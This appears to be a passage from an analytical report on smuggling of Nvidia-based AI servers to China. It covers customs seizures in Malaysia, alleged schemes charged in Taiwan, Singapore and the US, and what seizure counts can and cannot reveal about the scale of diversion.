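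### How three covered labels exposed 5,840 graphics cards

Chinese customs followed much of this sequence in March 2022 with a shipment of consumer graphics cards on its way into China. The case did not involve export controls, but it shows how a small physical clue can lead officers to identify a whole shipment.

PC Gamer's *$3M worth of AMD graphics cards seized by Chinese authorities* quotes a machine translation of the customs statement. Officers from two customs offices were jointly inspecting goods that a company had declared for import at Huanggang, a crossing between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. They noticed that three graphics cards had labels stuck over other labels, and that the specifications and models underneath did not match the declaration. The officers sent samples for identification, and customs concluded that all 5,840 cards differed from the declaration.

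Mayersen, in *Chinese customs seize thousands of GPUs from XFX*, describes the inspection as routine. If it was, the officers had no tip, and the covered labels were enough reason to look further.

More than three cards probably had covered labels. If only three of the 5,840 did, an officer who picked 100 cards at random would have had about a 5% chance of seeing even one. More likely, the number three means that the officers opened a few boxes and saw three examples, or that the original Chinese referred to three models of card. In either case, covered labels were probably common in the shipment.

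It is also unclear whether customs reached the full count by examining every card or by testing a few and assuming that the rest of each batch was the same. The second method is reasonable for sealed boxes from one factory. It would be riskier for a load that a smuggler had assembled from several sources, because customs could test a few uncontrolled chips on top and miss controlled ones underneath.

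News outlets disagree about the value of the goods. The translated statement puts it at over 20 million yuan, which Mayersen converts to $3.15 million, while Tom's Hardware reports that the cards were worth $3 million more than the company had declared. The first version fits the hardware better because it comes to about $540 a card, close to the $479 list price of AMD's Radeon RX 6700 XT, the model that Chinese media identified. PC Gamer suggests that the importer wanted to avoid tax, but the quoted customs statement gives no motive.

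The importer had declared particular models and specifications, so the officers could prove a mismatch by looking under a sticker. Officers at a transit hub may not have that advantage. If a shipment is declared only as "computer components", a graphics card of any model fits the description, and officers need to know which models require a permit before they can learn anything useful from the hidden label.

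### Expert examination and detention

Frontline officers deal with everything from frozen fish to aircraft parts, so few can be experts on AI chips. Customs services address this through "reachback", in which an officer sends photographs and documents to a specialist elsewhere and waits for an answer. Osborne recommends a standing network of such specialists in government, industry and universities, with a secure way to share files.

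Countries that took part in Cosmo 2 complained that they lacked quick and reliable reachback, according to McColm and colleagues. *Strengthening inter-agency cooperation and coordination*, a study of the Philippines, also found that the complexity of strategic goods makes it hard for frontline officers to identify them.

AI chips should be easier to assess than most controlled goods. An expert may have to analyse a chemical's purity or a pump's materials, but a handful of Nvidia models probably account for most diverted AI chips, and their performance figures are public. Once someone has identified the model, comparing it with the thresholds takes only simple arithmetic. An officer with a one-page list of model numbers could make a good first judgement without calling anyone.

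A hardware expert is more useful when the labels are missing or false, because the expert can recognise a baseboard from its layout and connectors, start the server, and read the chips' stored identities. In Malaysia, customs would naturally ask the trade ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat for this help, since it also knows whether the shipper gave notice.

Customs normally has to hold the goods while it waits for a ruling. McColm and colleagues describe how one British airport team detained two shipments during a two-day training event, obtained the technical details, and referred both to the licensing authority. Detention at that stage means only that officers have a question about the goods, which they may still release. A customs service that detains too many legitimate shipments will soon get complaints from airlines and exporters.

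The June find at Kuala Lumpur was announced 21 days later, and the October find 13 days later. That was enough time to identify the chips and check for a notice, although customs has not said what it did in that time. If the chips had been H20s, the AI chip directive would have given officers no ground to keep the servers, and the false description would have been their only one.

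## How cases in Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong, China and the United States came to light

Malaysian customs has not explained what led its officers to the two consignments at Kuala Lumpur. Authorities elsewhere have disclosed more about how they made their own finds, though seldom everything. In Taiwan, several agencies and a company have claimed a role in the same find. Most of the details below are allegations.

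### Taiwan: 130 servers for a room that could not power them

Taiwan's case is the closest to Kuala Lumpur's, because the authorities stopped AI servers leaving under false papers. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over an order for 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight, including one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two of Supermicro's, face charges of breach of trust and forgery, according to Taipei Times (2026). The ninth is accused only of helping to siphon money from a distributor, which is probably why Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight.

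Prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached China. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives this breakdown of the order:

- 50 servers went through Indonesia.
- 16 went directly to China.
- 8 went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then the mainland.
- 56 never left Taiwan. Their declared destination was a company in Japan.

At eight chips per server, 592 chips reached China and 448 stayed behind. The 16 direct deliveries are surprising, since Taiwanese officers could see from the papers or the booking that the cargo was going to China. But a direct route does help a smuggler in one way, because no second customs service can open the boxes.

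The defendants allegedly told their most important lies to the manufacturers, long before any server reached a port. The buyer was Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese server trader. *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on the trade newspaper Digitimes, describes the manufacturers' safeguards. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency, adds the prosecutors' account of how the group got past them.

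| Safeguard | What the defendants allegedly did |
|---|---|
| Supermicro sells B300 servers only to approved buyers | Flying Tiger obtained approval |
| The buyer promises not to resell to customers such as Chinese firms | Flying Tiger declared itself the end user and said it would install the servers in Taiwan |
| Staff inspect the site if the order is for eight servers or more | An Nvidia manager emailed senior colleagues that the check was complete |
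| The source of the money can reveal the real customer | A distributor, Albatron Technology, placed the order, and the Nvidia manager hid that Chinese companies were paying |
| The exporter declares the goods to customs | The group gave false descriptions and destinations |

An honest site inspection would have exposed the plan. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the rented computer room at Chief Telecom had too little power and bandwidth for 130 servers. An eight-chip B300 server can draw about 14 kilowatts, so the whole order would have needed around 1.8 megawatts before cooling. US guidance on diversion recommends this kind of check, but it is useless if the person who signs it off is part of the scheme. After the authorities raided its offices, Chief Telecom said it would cooperate fully with prosecutors (Lin, Yang and Chung, *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case*).

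According to 王, Flying Tiger's owner allegedly made $21.2 million by reselling the 74 servers, or about $287,000 each. In May prosecutors had valued the servers at about NT$10 million ($312,500) apiece, so the Chinese buyers would have paid nearly twice that. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* likewise puts the Chinese price of B300 servers at roughly double the American one.

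Prosecutors also allege that a Supermicro manager hinted to a colleague that he knew the servers were going to China, and that the colleague gave him a share of the money to keep the secret. They want the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, and have asked the court for leniency towards two others, who confessed to taking money from Albatron.

### Who found the 56 servers, and why the May reports give 50

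Customs had apparently stopped the servers from leaving before the coast guard seized them on prosecutors' orders. Reports that credit only customs, the coast guard or prosecutors describe different parts of the same operation.

On 20 May 2026 prosecutors sent the coast guard's Keelung investigators to search 12 locations, including suspects' homes and offices, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Lin and colleagues reproduce a coast guard photograph from that day showing the servers in a Keelung warehouse. The coast guard has since treated the case as its own success. 陳 (2026), in *管碧玲爆「50天圍捕暗黑勢力」！海巡首破AI伺服器走私中國*, called it the first time the service had cracked a case of AI servers being smuggled to China.

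In August, customs officials "detected irregularities" in the 56 servers declared for Japan and stopped their export, according to prosecutors cited by Taipei Times. Most likely, customs refused to release the shipment and the coast guard later seized the servers from the warehouse where they were being held.

It is less clear what the irregularities were. In May prosecutors alleged that the suspects had put a false product name on the export declaration along with the false destination, and Taiwan News reported that the declarations understated the technology. A careful officer could have noticed that such a description didn't match the boxes, but customs officers might equally have checked the shipment because someone told them to.

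SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* traces the Taiwan case to a drug investigation. If true, this would explain why the coast guard, which pursues drug smugglers at sea, searched offices for computers. The claim needs confirmation because it rests on a single Taiwanese broadcaster.

Supermicro is the other candidate. Its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), a letter to customers dated 1 July, says the company had been giving the Taiwanese authorities information for several months and credits the arrests to its cooperation. The company had good reason to publicize its help, since US prosecutors had charged its co-founder with smuggling in March. Still, "several months" before 1 July probably means that it began helping before the May searches.

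Investigators probably had a lead before customs stopped the 56 servers, because Taiwanese customs had failed to stop the other 74 and searching 12 addresses in one day takes preparation. A routine customs check could have started the case, but the authorities would then have had to identify the suspects and their premises quickly.

Investigators reported seizing 50 servers in the May search. The August figure of 56 is the number of servers in the order that had not left Taiwan (130 minus 74). 王 describes these 56 as what remained of the last of three deliveries. No published account explains the difference of six. The authorities may have found those servers later, perhaps in a second round of raids in late June, or customs may have been holding them somewhere else.

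The May count may also have been approximate. Asia Times' *China's H200 hunger drives Nvidia chip smugglers to Japan route* (2026) reported "roughly 50" seized servers, but The Standard's *Taiwan probes alleged attempt to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* quoted a prosecutors' spokesman as saying that some of the roughly 50 had already cleared customs and left the island. Servers that had left could not have been among those just seized, so he was probably using the number loosely to describe the deal as it then appeared.

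Other details also changed between May and August. Prosecutors first said that more than ten servers reached Hong Kong through a third place, but the indictment lists eight. Lin and colleagues identified the chips as GB300s, which Nvidia sells in a different kind of system, while the indictment identifies them as B300s. The August figures are the better ones to use. The number of servers that allegedly went through Indonesia is also 50, which is a confusing coincidence.

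### Singapore: an anonymous tip and 917 servers

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip that servers that might contain Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia, and perhaps further. Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

Prosecutors have added defendants in stages:

| Date | Defendants | Main allegation |
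|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Two executives of the technology company Aperia, and Li Ming, who controlled a firm called Luxuriate Your Life | They lied to suppliers about who would use the servers |
| April 2026 | Aperia's chief financial officer | She took part in the fraud |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | The firms made false representations |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that bought servers from Aperia | He consented to those companies' money laundering |

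The Aperia executives are accused of lying to Dell, Supermicro and Asus from November 2023 to February 2025 by telling them that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Li allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. Leasing is a convenient cover story because a supplier would expect a leasing firm to want many machines for unnamed customers.

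The November charges involve more servers than any others in the case. Shi faces 41 charges, one for each transaction in which his two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired servers from Aperia International, for a total of 917. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud, since Aperia had allegedly obtained them by lying. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the charges as concerning money laundering by the two companies.

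If prosecutors can prove these sales, they will also have strong evidence against Aperia, because a company that resold 917 servers was not their end user, whether or not the servers went to Shenzhen.

By mid-November 2026, five people faced charges. Prosecutors charged four companies in July, while AsiaOne counts six in court because it includes the two linked to Shi. The Home Affairs Ministry confirmed that it had also looked into a former controller of the Singapore cloud computing company Megaspeed, who is not one of the defendants.

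It is a fairly safe inference that the machines were AI servers. The authorities said the machines most likely contained items under US export controls. *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025) reports that prosecutors put the amount involved at about $250 million for the two Aperia executives and $140 million for Li. Dividing $250 million by 917 servers gives about $273,000 each, close to the price of a machine with eight H100s. But the dollar amount and the server count come from different stages of the case and may cover different purchases.

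The tip came after the servers had gone to Malaysia, and in March 2025 Singapore was still trying to find out whether they had stayed there. The assets police announced in July 2026 were a S$55 million bungalow, which they barred the owner from selling, and about S$1 million in bank accounts.

### Hong Kong: server parts without any known AI chips

No public evidence links AI chips to either of the two Hong Kong seizures that turn up in searches for smuggled AI servers.

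The larger one took place on 30 April and 1 May 2025, when officers inspected two ships about to leave the Kwai Chung container port, one for Pakistan and one for Thailand (Hong Kong Customs, 2025). Five containers held suspected smuggled electronics worth about HK$120 million ($15 million), including processors, desktop computers, servers, hard disks and accessories. Customs credited "intelligence analysis and risk assessment", the same phrase it used for the container bound for Malaysia later that year.

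The announcement mentions servers but not what was in them. Some could have been AI servers, since a few dozen would account for the entire value, but the desktops and hard disks suggest a mixed load of ordinary or second-hand equipment. The ships were also heading away from China. In the US case against Supermicro's co-founder, servers allegedly went through Thailand to China, and a smuggler with AI servers already in Hong Kong would have little reason to send them back.

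Customs alleged a breach of the law against exporting cargo not listed on the manifest, rather than of export controls. That law applies to hard disks as much as to AI chips. Officers had made no arrests when they announced the find on 9 May, but did not rule them out.

The other seizure was in 2024. SCMP's *Hong Kong customs seizes 596 high-end CPUs in cross-border smuggling case* reports that officers stopped a Mercedes on its way to the mainland at the Shenzhen Bay crossing and found 596 server processors, worth about HK$12 million ($1.5 million), in secret compartments in the boot. Officers arrested the driver, a 51-year-old businessman. A customs investigator said the processors supported artificial intelligence and cloud services.

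That is true of nearly any server processor. But a central processing unit is not an AI chip, and the US performance thresholds for AI chips are not aimed at it. Customs said the likely motive was to avoid tax, and estimated that the smugglers could have avoided about HK$3 million. It is unclear why officers chose this car. They might have had a tip or noticed something odd about the boot.

The case still shows what a smuggler can hide in a car. Nobody could hide a 130-kilogram server behind a false panel, but an accelerator card is about the size of a large hardback book. Fifty cards at $25,000 each would have been worth nearly as much as the 596 processors. A smuggler willing to take servers apart can therefore drive the cards over the last few kilometres instead of using air cargo, and the officer at the border will be looking for hidden compartments rather than false waybills.

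### Mainland China: port checks for Beijing's own reasons

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major Chinese ports had begun strict checks on semiconductor shipments. Regulators had told Chinese companies to stop ordering the chips Nvidia designed for their market, and the checks were originally meant to ensure that they had. Officers then extended the checks to more advanced chips, including those smuggled in despite the US controls.

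The checks covered Nvidia chips arriving at their final destination by any route, including some that were legal to export from the United States. Officers were carrying out a government policy, so they didn't need a false declaration or a tip to inspect a shipment. An importer whose paperwork was in order could still have problems at customs for buying Nvidia chips.

China has continued to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips. Besides holding back imports of the H200, the government had by May 2026 banned a graphics card that Nvidia built to comply with the US rules, according to Asia Times.

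Chinese customs officers and the US Commerce Department may want to stop the same shipment for different reasons. The United States wants to keep computing power out of China, while Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy it at home. Chinese customs will probably ease its checks if domestic chips fall short, and it has no obvious interest in helping foreign investigators trace a serial number. When a journalist asked about Taiwan's arrests in May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that it was not a foreign affairs question and that he was not aware of the matter.

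The checks could nevertheless make smuggling harder, because a diverter who has got a server through Taiwan and Malaysia must now also get it past officers in Shenzhen who are looking for Nvidia chips. Without figures for what the officers found, it is impossible to tell how many shipments the checks have stopped. It is also unclear whether they were still as strict a year later.

### The United States: a co-founder and dummy servers

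The US case against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw is by far the largest of these cases by value. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges against Liaw and two others, a Supermicro sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three tried to divert more than $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China, about 16 times the value of the orders in Operation Gatekeeper.

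Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that the servers were assembled in the United States and sold to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, which was allegedly a stop on the way to Chinese customers. Asia Times describes a route through Taiwan, Thailand and Hong Kong. As in the Singapore case, the alleged lie was about the end user. Supermicro's records would show a sale to a real company in a country that could lawfully receive the servers.

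Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) later identified the buyer as a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort. The same sources said Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was one of several end customers. Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

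Prosecutors also allege that dummy servers replaced the real ones during inspections, which could fool anyone who only counted boxes and read labels.

Manufacturers and governments rely on site visits as one of their main safeguards after a sale, but these allegedly failed in both the US and Taiwanese cases. Inspectors in the US case were allegedly shown fake machines. The Taiwanese case involved real machines, but someone allegedly filed a false report of a satisfactory inspection. Manufacturers that use their own local sales staff as inspectors are vulnerable to such false reports, because those staff may profit from the sale.

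It is unclear what first alerted the US investigators. The dummy servers probably didn't, since somebody must already have had doubts to look closely at them. The case could have started with bank records, an employee, a competitor or a discrepancy in a support request.

Liaw and one co-defendant were arrested in California, and a third defendant was still at large in May 2026. Liaw has left Supermicro's board. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said in August that it had dismissed several employees after an internal investigation. None of this establishes that the defendants are guilty.

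### Tips and inspections compared

The table includes the Kuala Lumpur case, Operation Gatekeeper and the graphics cards that Chinese officers found at Huanggang in 2022, so that readers can compare all the discoveries.

| Case | Known to involve AI chips? | What triggered the discovery | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2026 | Yes | Customs noticed irregularities; a drug investigation and information from Supermicro may have come earlier | Mixed, probably outside information |
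| Singapore, 2025–26 | Very likely | Anonymous tip | Outside information |
| Hong Kong containers, 2025 | No | "Intelligence analysis and risk assessment" | Mixed |
| Hong Kong car, 2024 | No, server processors | Border stop, reason unclear | Unknown |
| Chinese ports, 2025 | Yes | Government campaign against imports of Nvidia chips | Targeted inspection |
| US case against Supermicro's co-founder, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
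| Operation Gatekeeper, 2025 | Yes | Tip about pallets in New Jersey exposed the false descriptions | Outside information |
| Kuala Lumpur, June and October 2026 | Yes, according to customs | Inspections in the free zone, reason undisclosed | Unknown |
| Huanggang, 2022 | No, consumer graphics cards | Labels stuck over other labels | Apparently routine inspection |

Among the cases where the trigger is known, outside information exposed more than routine inspection did. Tips set off the Singapore investigation and revealed the false descriptions in Operation Gatekeeper. A tip probably led to the Taiwan case too, although customs may have played a larger role there. Only the Huanggang find appears to have come from an observant officer with no prior lead, and it involved gaming hardware that raised no export control issue.

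The Kuala Lumpur cases could change this comparison. If Malaysian officers found both consignments without a tip, routine inspection would account for two of the most important discoveries, although the October find may have followed from the June investigation.

The public record could overstate or understate how much routine inspections find. An agency that wants to protect an informant may describe a search prompted by a tip as an ordinary inspection. But routine inspections may also have led to detentions that customs services never announced, especially if the owner abandoned the goods and nobody went to court. Tips are more likely to lead to cases that journalists cover, because they tend to point to people and companies rather than to a single box.

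Tips also tend to arrive late. In Singapore the servers had already left the country, and the Taiwanese authorities seized 56 of 130. Port inspections catch fewer schemes, but officers can still seize the goods they find. If a lead reaches customs before a shipment leaves, officers know what to look for and can still seize it, which is probably what happened in Keelung.

A tip also requires an outsider who knows enough to be suspicious or an insider willing to talk. The Taiwanese indictment describes a scheme designed to leave few such people. The manager who was supposed to check the site allegedly took part, and a colleague who worked out the truth allegedly took a share of the profits instead of reporting it. If everyone who knows about the servers is being paid, they may be found only if an officer opens a box.

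## What seizure figures show about the scale of diversion

Malaysian customs has given details of only two seizures of AI servers in 2026. Any estimate of how many other shipments got through depends almost entirely on the share that customs catches, which nobody has measured.

### From seizures to shipments

The basic relation is:

expected seizures = N × i × d

Here N is the number of illicit shipments, i is the chance that customs inspects any one of them, and d is the chance that an inspection finds the goods. The interception rate, the share of illicit shipments that customs stops, is i times d. If officers inspect one illicit shipment in five and recognise the servers in half of those, the rate is 10%.

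Dividing the number of seizures by the share of illicit shipments that customs catches gives an estimate of the total number of illicit shipments. For two seizures, the estimate is 4 shipments if customs catches half of them, 20 if it catches 10%, and 200 if it catches 1%.

Chance makes the estimate even less certain. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. Under that model, a hub that averages two seizures a year will have none in about one year out of seven, even if smugglers and officers change nothing. If a hub records two seizures in a year, the 95% range for its underlying annual average is about 0.24 to 7.2. These limits are the averages at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more seizures (at 0.24) or of two or fewer (at 7.2).

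| Interception rate | Simple estimate of illicit shipments | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 to 14 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 to 72 |
| 5% | 40 | 5 to 144 |
| 1% | 200 | 24 to 720 |

No range starts below 2 because customs has already found two shipments. The Poisson method works best for low interception rates. At a 50% rate, it gives a slightly wider range than the exact calculation, which gives 2 to 11.

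The table also assumes that the two finds were independent, but they may not have been. Customs suspects that the same network was behind both, and the June investigation may have led officers to the October servers. At a 10% interception rate, counting the finds as one event gives a range of 1 to 56 shipments. If all five cases that customs has linked to the network were independent seizures, the range would be 16 to 117.

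Estimating the number of chips from the number of shipments also requires assuming that seized shipments are typical in size. The two seized consignments averaged 51 servers, so 20 shipments of that size would contain about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips at eight per server. But large consignments are easier to notice. If customs officers are therefore more likely to inspect them, the average seized shipment is larger than the average smuggled one, and this estimate is too high.

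### Why seizures can rise when smuggling does not

If Malaysia announces four seizures in 2027, smuggling may have doubled, but any change in i or d would also change the count.

A new law can have this effect overnight. *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (The Star, 2025) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry saw no breach of the Strategic Trade Act in the alleged shipment of Nvidia servers from Singapore, because AI chips were not on the Act's control list. The ministry said much the same in June 2025 (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used*, 2025). A permit rule for AI chip exports then took effect immediately on 14 July (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025).

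Suppose 20 diverted shipments a year passed through Malaysia both before and after the new rule in July 2025. If officers had no grounds to stop any of them before the rule and caught 10% afterwards, expected seizures would rise from zero to two a year while smuggling stayed the same. The real effect was probably smaller, since officers could already act against false declarations. The June find also came almost eleven months after the rule, so the rule alone does not explain the timing very well.

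Officers also had more reason to search. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the US government had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that the trade minister had formed a task force with the digital minister.

The Vibes' *Customs records RM1.3 billion in seizures as focus shifts to high-impact cases* (2025) reports that Malaysian customs seized 28% more by value in the first seven months of 2025 than a year earlier, in 90 fewer cases (4,438 in total). The average value per case therefore rose by about 30%, to roughly RM290,000. Customs chief Anis Rizana Mohd Zainudin attributed the increase to a deliberate shift from counting cases to targeting high-value containers and goods. Neither the total value nor the number of cases is therefore a reliable measure, on its own, of whether smuggling grew or shrank.

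Seizing AI servers helps customs meet a target based on value. Kuala Lumpur's airport accounted for RM78.24 million of seizures and recovered duties in those seven months, and the servers found in June 2026 were worth two-thirds of that amount. However, Anis also wanted enforcement to prevent revenue losses, and hardly any tax is due on a server in transit. The new strategy probably made officers more interested in expensive electronics, but it is hard to say by how much.

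A single informant can also produce a run of seizures. If a company starts giving the authorities information, as Supermicro says it did in Taiwan, seizures may increase for a few months and then stop once investigators have followed up every lead.

Other data could help to separate these explanations:

| Reason for more seizures | What else would probably happen |
|---|---|
| More smuggling | Officers find more per hundred inspections, without new leads or better methods |
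| More searching | Inspections rise at least as fast as finds |
| A new law | Officers start to seize goods that they used to release |
| A good informant | Several finds come close together and involve the same people |

Customs has not published the number of inspections, so outsiders cannot check the first two rows. The suspected link between the June and October shipments fits the last row, but two finds are too few to establish a trend.

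### What research on drug seizures adds

Researchers who study drug markets have struggled with this problem for decades, even though they have far more data. The economist Peter Reuter has argued that drug seizures depend on how much smugglers ship, how skilled the authorities are, and how much care the smugglers take. In the seizure equation, a smuggler's care lowers both i and d. Smugglers who can replace a lost load cheaply have less reason to be careful, so seizures can rise simply because the drug has become cheaper at the source.

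US federal agencies were seizing many times as much cocaine at the end of the 1980s as at the beginning, but the retail price fell by more than half. If seizures had removed a growing share of the supply, the price should have risen. Much of the increase in seizures evidently came from a larger trade.

Cocaine researchers at least have an independent estimate of total production, because satellites can photograph coca fields. The *World Drug Report 2025*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, puts global production in 2023 at about 3,700 tonnes and seizures at about 2,275 tonnes. Dividing seizures by production gives an interception rate of 61%, which is almost certainly too high. The production estimate is for pure cocaine, while seized cocaine often contains other substances, and two agencies may report the same seizure.

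Malaysia's two seizures of AI servers are too few to show the scale of diversion. Drug researchers cannot estimate the size of their market even with thousands of seizures a year. AI servers are easier to count than cocaine in one respect, because each machine and chip has a serial number that investigators with access could use to remove duplicates from the total.

### Errors in the published totals

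The public also learns of seizures late. Kuala Lumpur customs announced both server finds within three weeks, but took 55 days to announce the contraband cigarettes found in the same free zone on 8 August 2025. With a similar delay, a find from late October 2026 could still have been unannounced in early December, and a count for all of 2026 would not be complete until about the end of February 2027.

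Other seizures are never announced individually. Customs mentioned at least five cases linked to the suspected network, but dates and quantities are public for only two. The remaining cases may have involved little or nothing, as the total value suggests, or customs may be withholding details to protect the investigation. There may also be unannounced cases unconnected to this network. An announced seizure can also prove mistaken if the owner later shows that the goods needed no permit.

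The reported value of a seizure is a poor substitute for a count of the goods. Customs apparently valued both server consignments by multiplying a fixed price by the number of machines, and it seems to have done the same with alcohol. The Star's *Customs seize nearly RM1.19mil in drugs, cash and liquor at KLIA* (2026) describes an April seizure of 17,043.6 litres of liquor worth RM221,566.80, which is exactly RM13 a litre. The unpaid duties and taxes on the liquor were RM430,835.64, nearly twice its value. Including them would almost triple the total value for the same quantity of liquor.

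Taxes make much less difference to AI servers, but the choice of measure still matters. From June to October 2026, the value of the seized servers fell by 6% and their number fell by 58%. It is unclear whether their total computing power rose or fell, because customs has not disclosed the chip models.

Chip counts can mislead even more when they don't specify the models. Hong Kong Customs once found about 225,000 suspected smuggled electronic chips in the boot of a car at the Shenzhen Bay crossing and estimated their market value at about HK$6.25 million ($800,000), or less than $4 each. If each server held eight AI chips, the two Kuala Lumpur consignments would have contained only 816, but customs valued those servers at about $25 million.

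Headline totals can include unrelated goods. Kosmo's *Kastam rampas cip AI, cecair vape methamphetamine nilai RM54.1 juta* (2026) gives a total of RM54.1 million, which covers both the June servers and methamphetamine vape cartridges from a separate case.

Combining figures from several agencies or countries raises the risk of double counting. In Taiwan, the 50 seized servers in the May reports and the 56 in the August indictment almost certainly overlap. The servers found at Kuala Lumpur came from another Asian country, and that country's prosecutors may later include them in a total of illegal exports. Adding that total to Malaysia's seizures would count those servers twice.

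Smugglers can also change routes, so one hub's figures are a poor guide to diversion across the region. Suppose 20 illicit shipments a year pass through a hub that catches 10% of them, an average of two seizures. If 15 of those shipments move to a hub that catches 2%, the first hub averages 0.5 seizures a year and the second 0.3. Total seizures fall by more than half, although the number of shipments hasn't changed.

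Magliocca and colleagues (2019) simulated cocaine trafficking in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* and found that traffickers spread to new places in response to interdiction. The alleged Taiwanese smugglers had several routes within a single scheme, including Indonesia, Japan and direct shipment to China, so they could have switched quickly.

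### Taiwan's 43% is not a national interception rate

The Taiwan case seems to provide an interception rate, which is missing for Malaysia. Prosecutors say that the accused group obtained 130 servers and that the authorities stopped 56 of them, or 43%. At that rate, two seizures in Kuala Lumpur would suggest a total of only four or five illicit shipments.

But the 43% figure covers one scheme of 130 servers, which is public knowledge only because investigators discovered it. Undiscovered schemes have an interception rate of zero. If nine other groups had each moved 130 servers undetected, the overall rate would be 56 out of 1,300, or about 4%.

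Adding another known case would also change the result. Singapore's prosecutors have brought charges over 917 servers, and the tip that started the investigation came after servers had left for Malaysia. If all 917 were diverted and the authorities recovered none, the combined rate for the two cases would be about 5%. Neither assumption is certain, but the calculation shows that a single scheme is weak evidence of the overall rate.

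Even within the Taiwanese scheme, 43% is an average of very different results. Focus Taiwan breaks the order down by transaction:

| Transaction | Servers | Reached Chinese buyers | Seized | Share seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0% |
| Third | 64 | 8 | 56 | 88% |

The authorities caught none of the first 66 servers and then 56 of the last 64, probably after receiving a lead, so the overall share of about two in five does not reflect a steady rate of detection. The servers from the first two transactions travelled in three batches. If the last transaction's 8 exported servers and 56 seized ones were one consignment each, the authorities stopped one consignment out of five, or 20%. That figure is more relevant to the seizure equation because N counts shipments, but it still comes from a single scheme.

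The economics of smuggling also make 43% look too high for the trade as a whole. In May prosecutors valued the servers at about $312,500 each, according to Focus Taiwan, and the alleged ringleader made about $287,000 on each one that reached China. On those figures, a smuggler who paid for every server would break even after losing 48% of them, before paying accomplices or lawyers, so regularly losing 43% would leave little profit to justify the risk of prison.

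This gives a rough upper limit on the interception rate. If smugglers operate for years and have a realistic idea of their losses, the authorities are probably catching well under half of their shipments. The limit would be higher for groups that have better margins or make the buyer pay for lost servers. Cocaine smugglers can survive much heavier losses because cocaine costs a small fraction of its American wholesale price at the source.

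### Malaysia's 2025 inquiry

A search that finds no smuggling does not prove that there is none. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said the authorities had found no evidence of AI chip smuggling. Less than a year later, customs officers announced that they had found 72 servers.

News outlets reported the minister's conclusion differently. Bernama's *MITI Finds No Evidence Of AI Chips Smuggling* (2025) says the ministry had found no evidence of any incidents, while Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) says there was no evidence of "large-scale" smuggling. The second claim is much weaker, because it could be true even if a few consignments of 50 servers had been smuggled. Both reports quote the minister as saying that the authorities had found nothing so far, and Bernama adds that the investigation was continuing.

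The finding depended on the scope of the inquiry. In March the ministry had set out to establish whether the alleged shipments from Singapore had broken Malaysian law, according to The Star's *Malaysia data centre market shaken by Singapore’s chip smuggling probe* (2025). At the time, Malaysia did not control AI chips. Someone could have sent a correctly described AI server on to China in breach of US rules without breaking the Strategic Trade Act, and an inquiry into offences under that Act would have found none.

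The findings also depended on where investigators looked. Investigators, including police, customs and the communications regulator, asked data centre companies whether the servers had gone to the right parties. This is a sensible way to find servers inside Malaysia, but it would miss a crate that spent two days in an airport warehouse under a false description, because no data centre would have heard of it. None of these public accounts mentions a programme of opening transit cargo.

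Some of the conclusions also came very early. Bernama's *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case* quotes the minister telling parliament on 6 March that no findings or reports indicated that the transfers had taken place. His ministry had confirmed only two days earlier that it was taking steps to find out whether anyone had broken the law.

Free Malaysia Today reports that local investigators found no evidence that the servers from Singapore had reached the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. If the servers entered Malaysia, as Singapore said, they probably went somewhere else. This points towards diversion, possibly using an invented end user, although a legitimate change of plan could also explain it.

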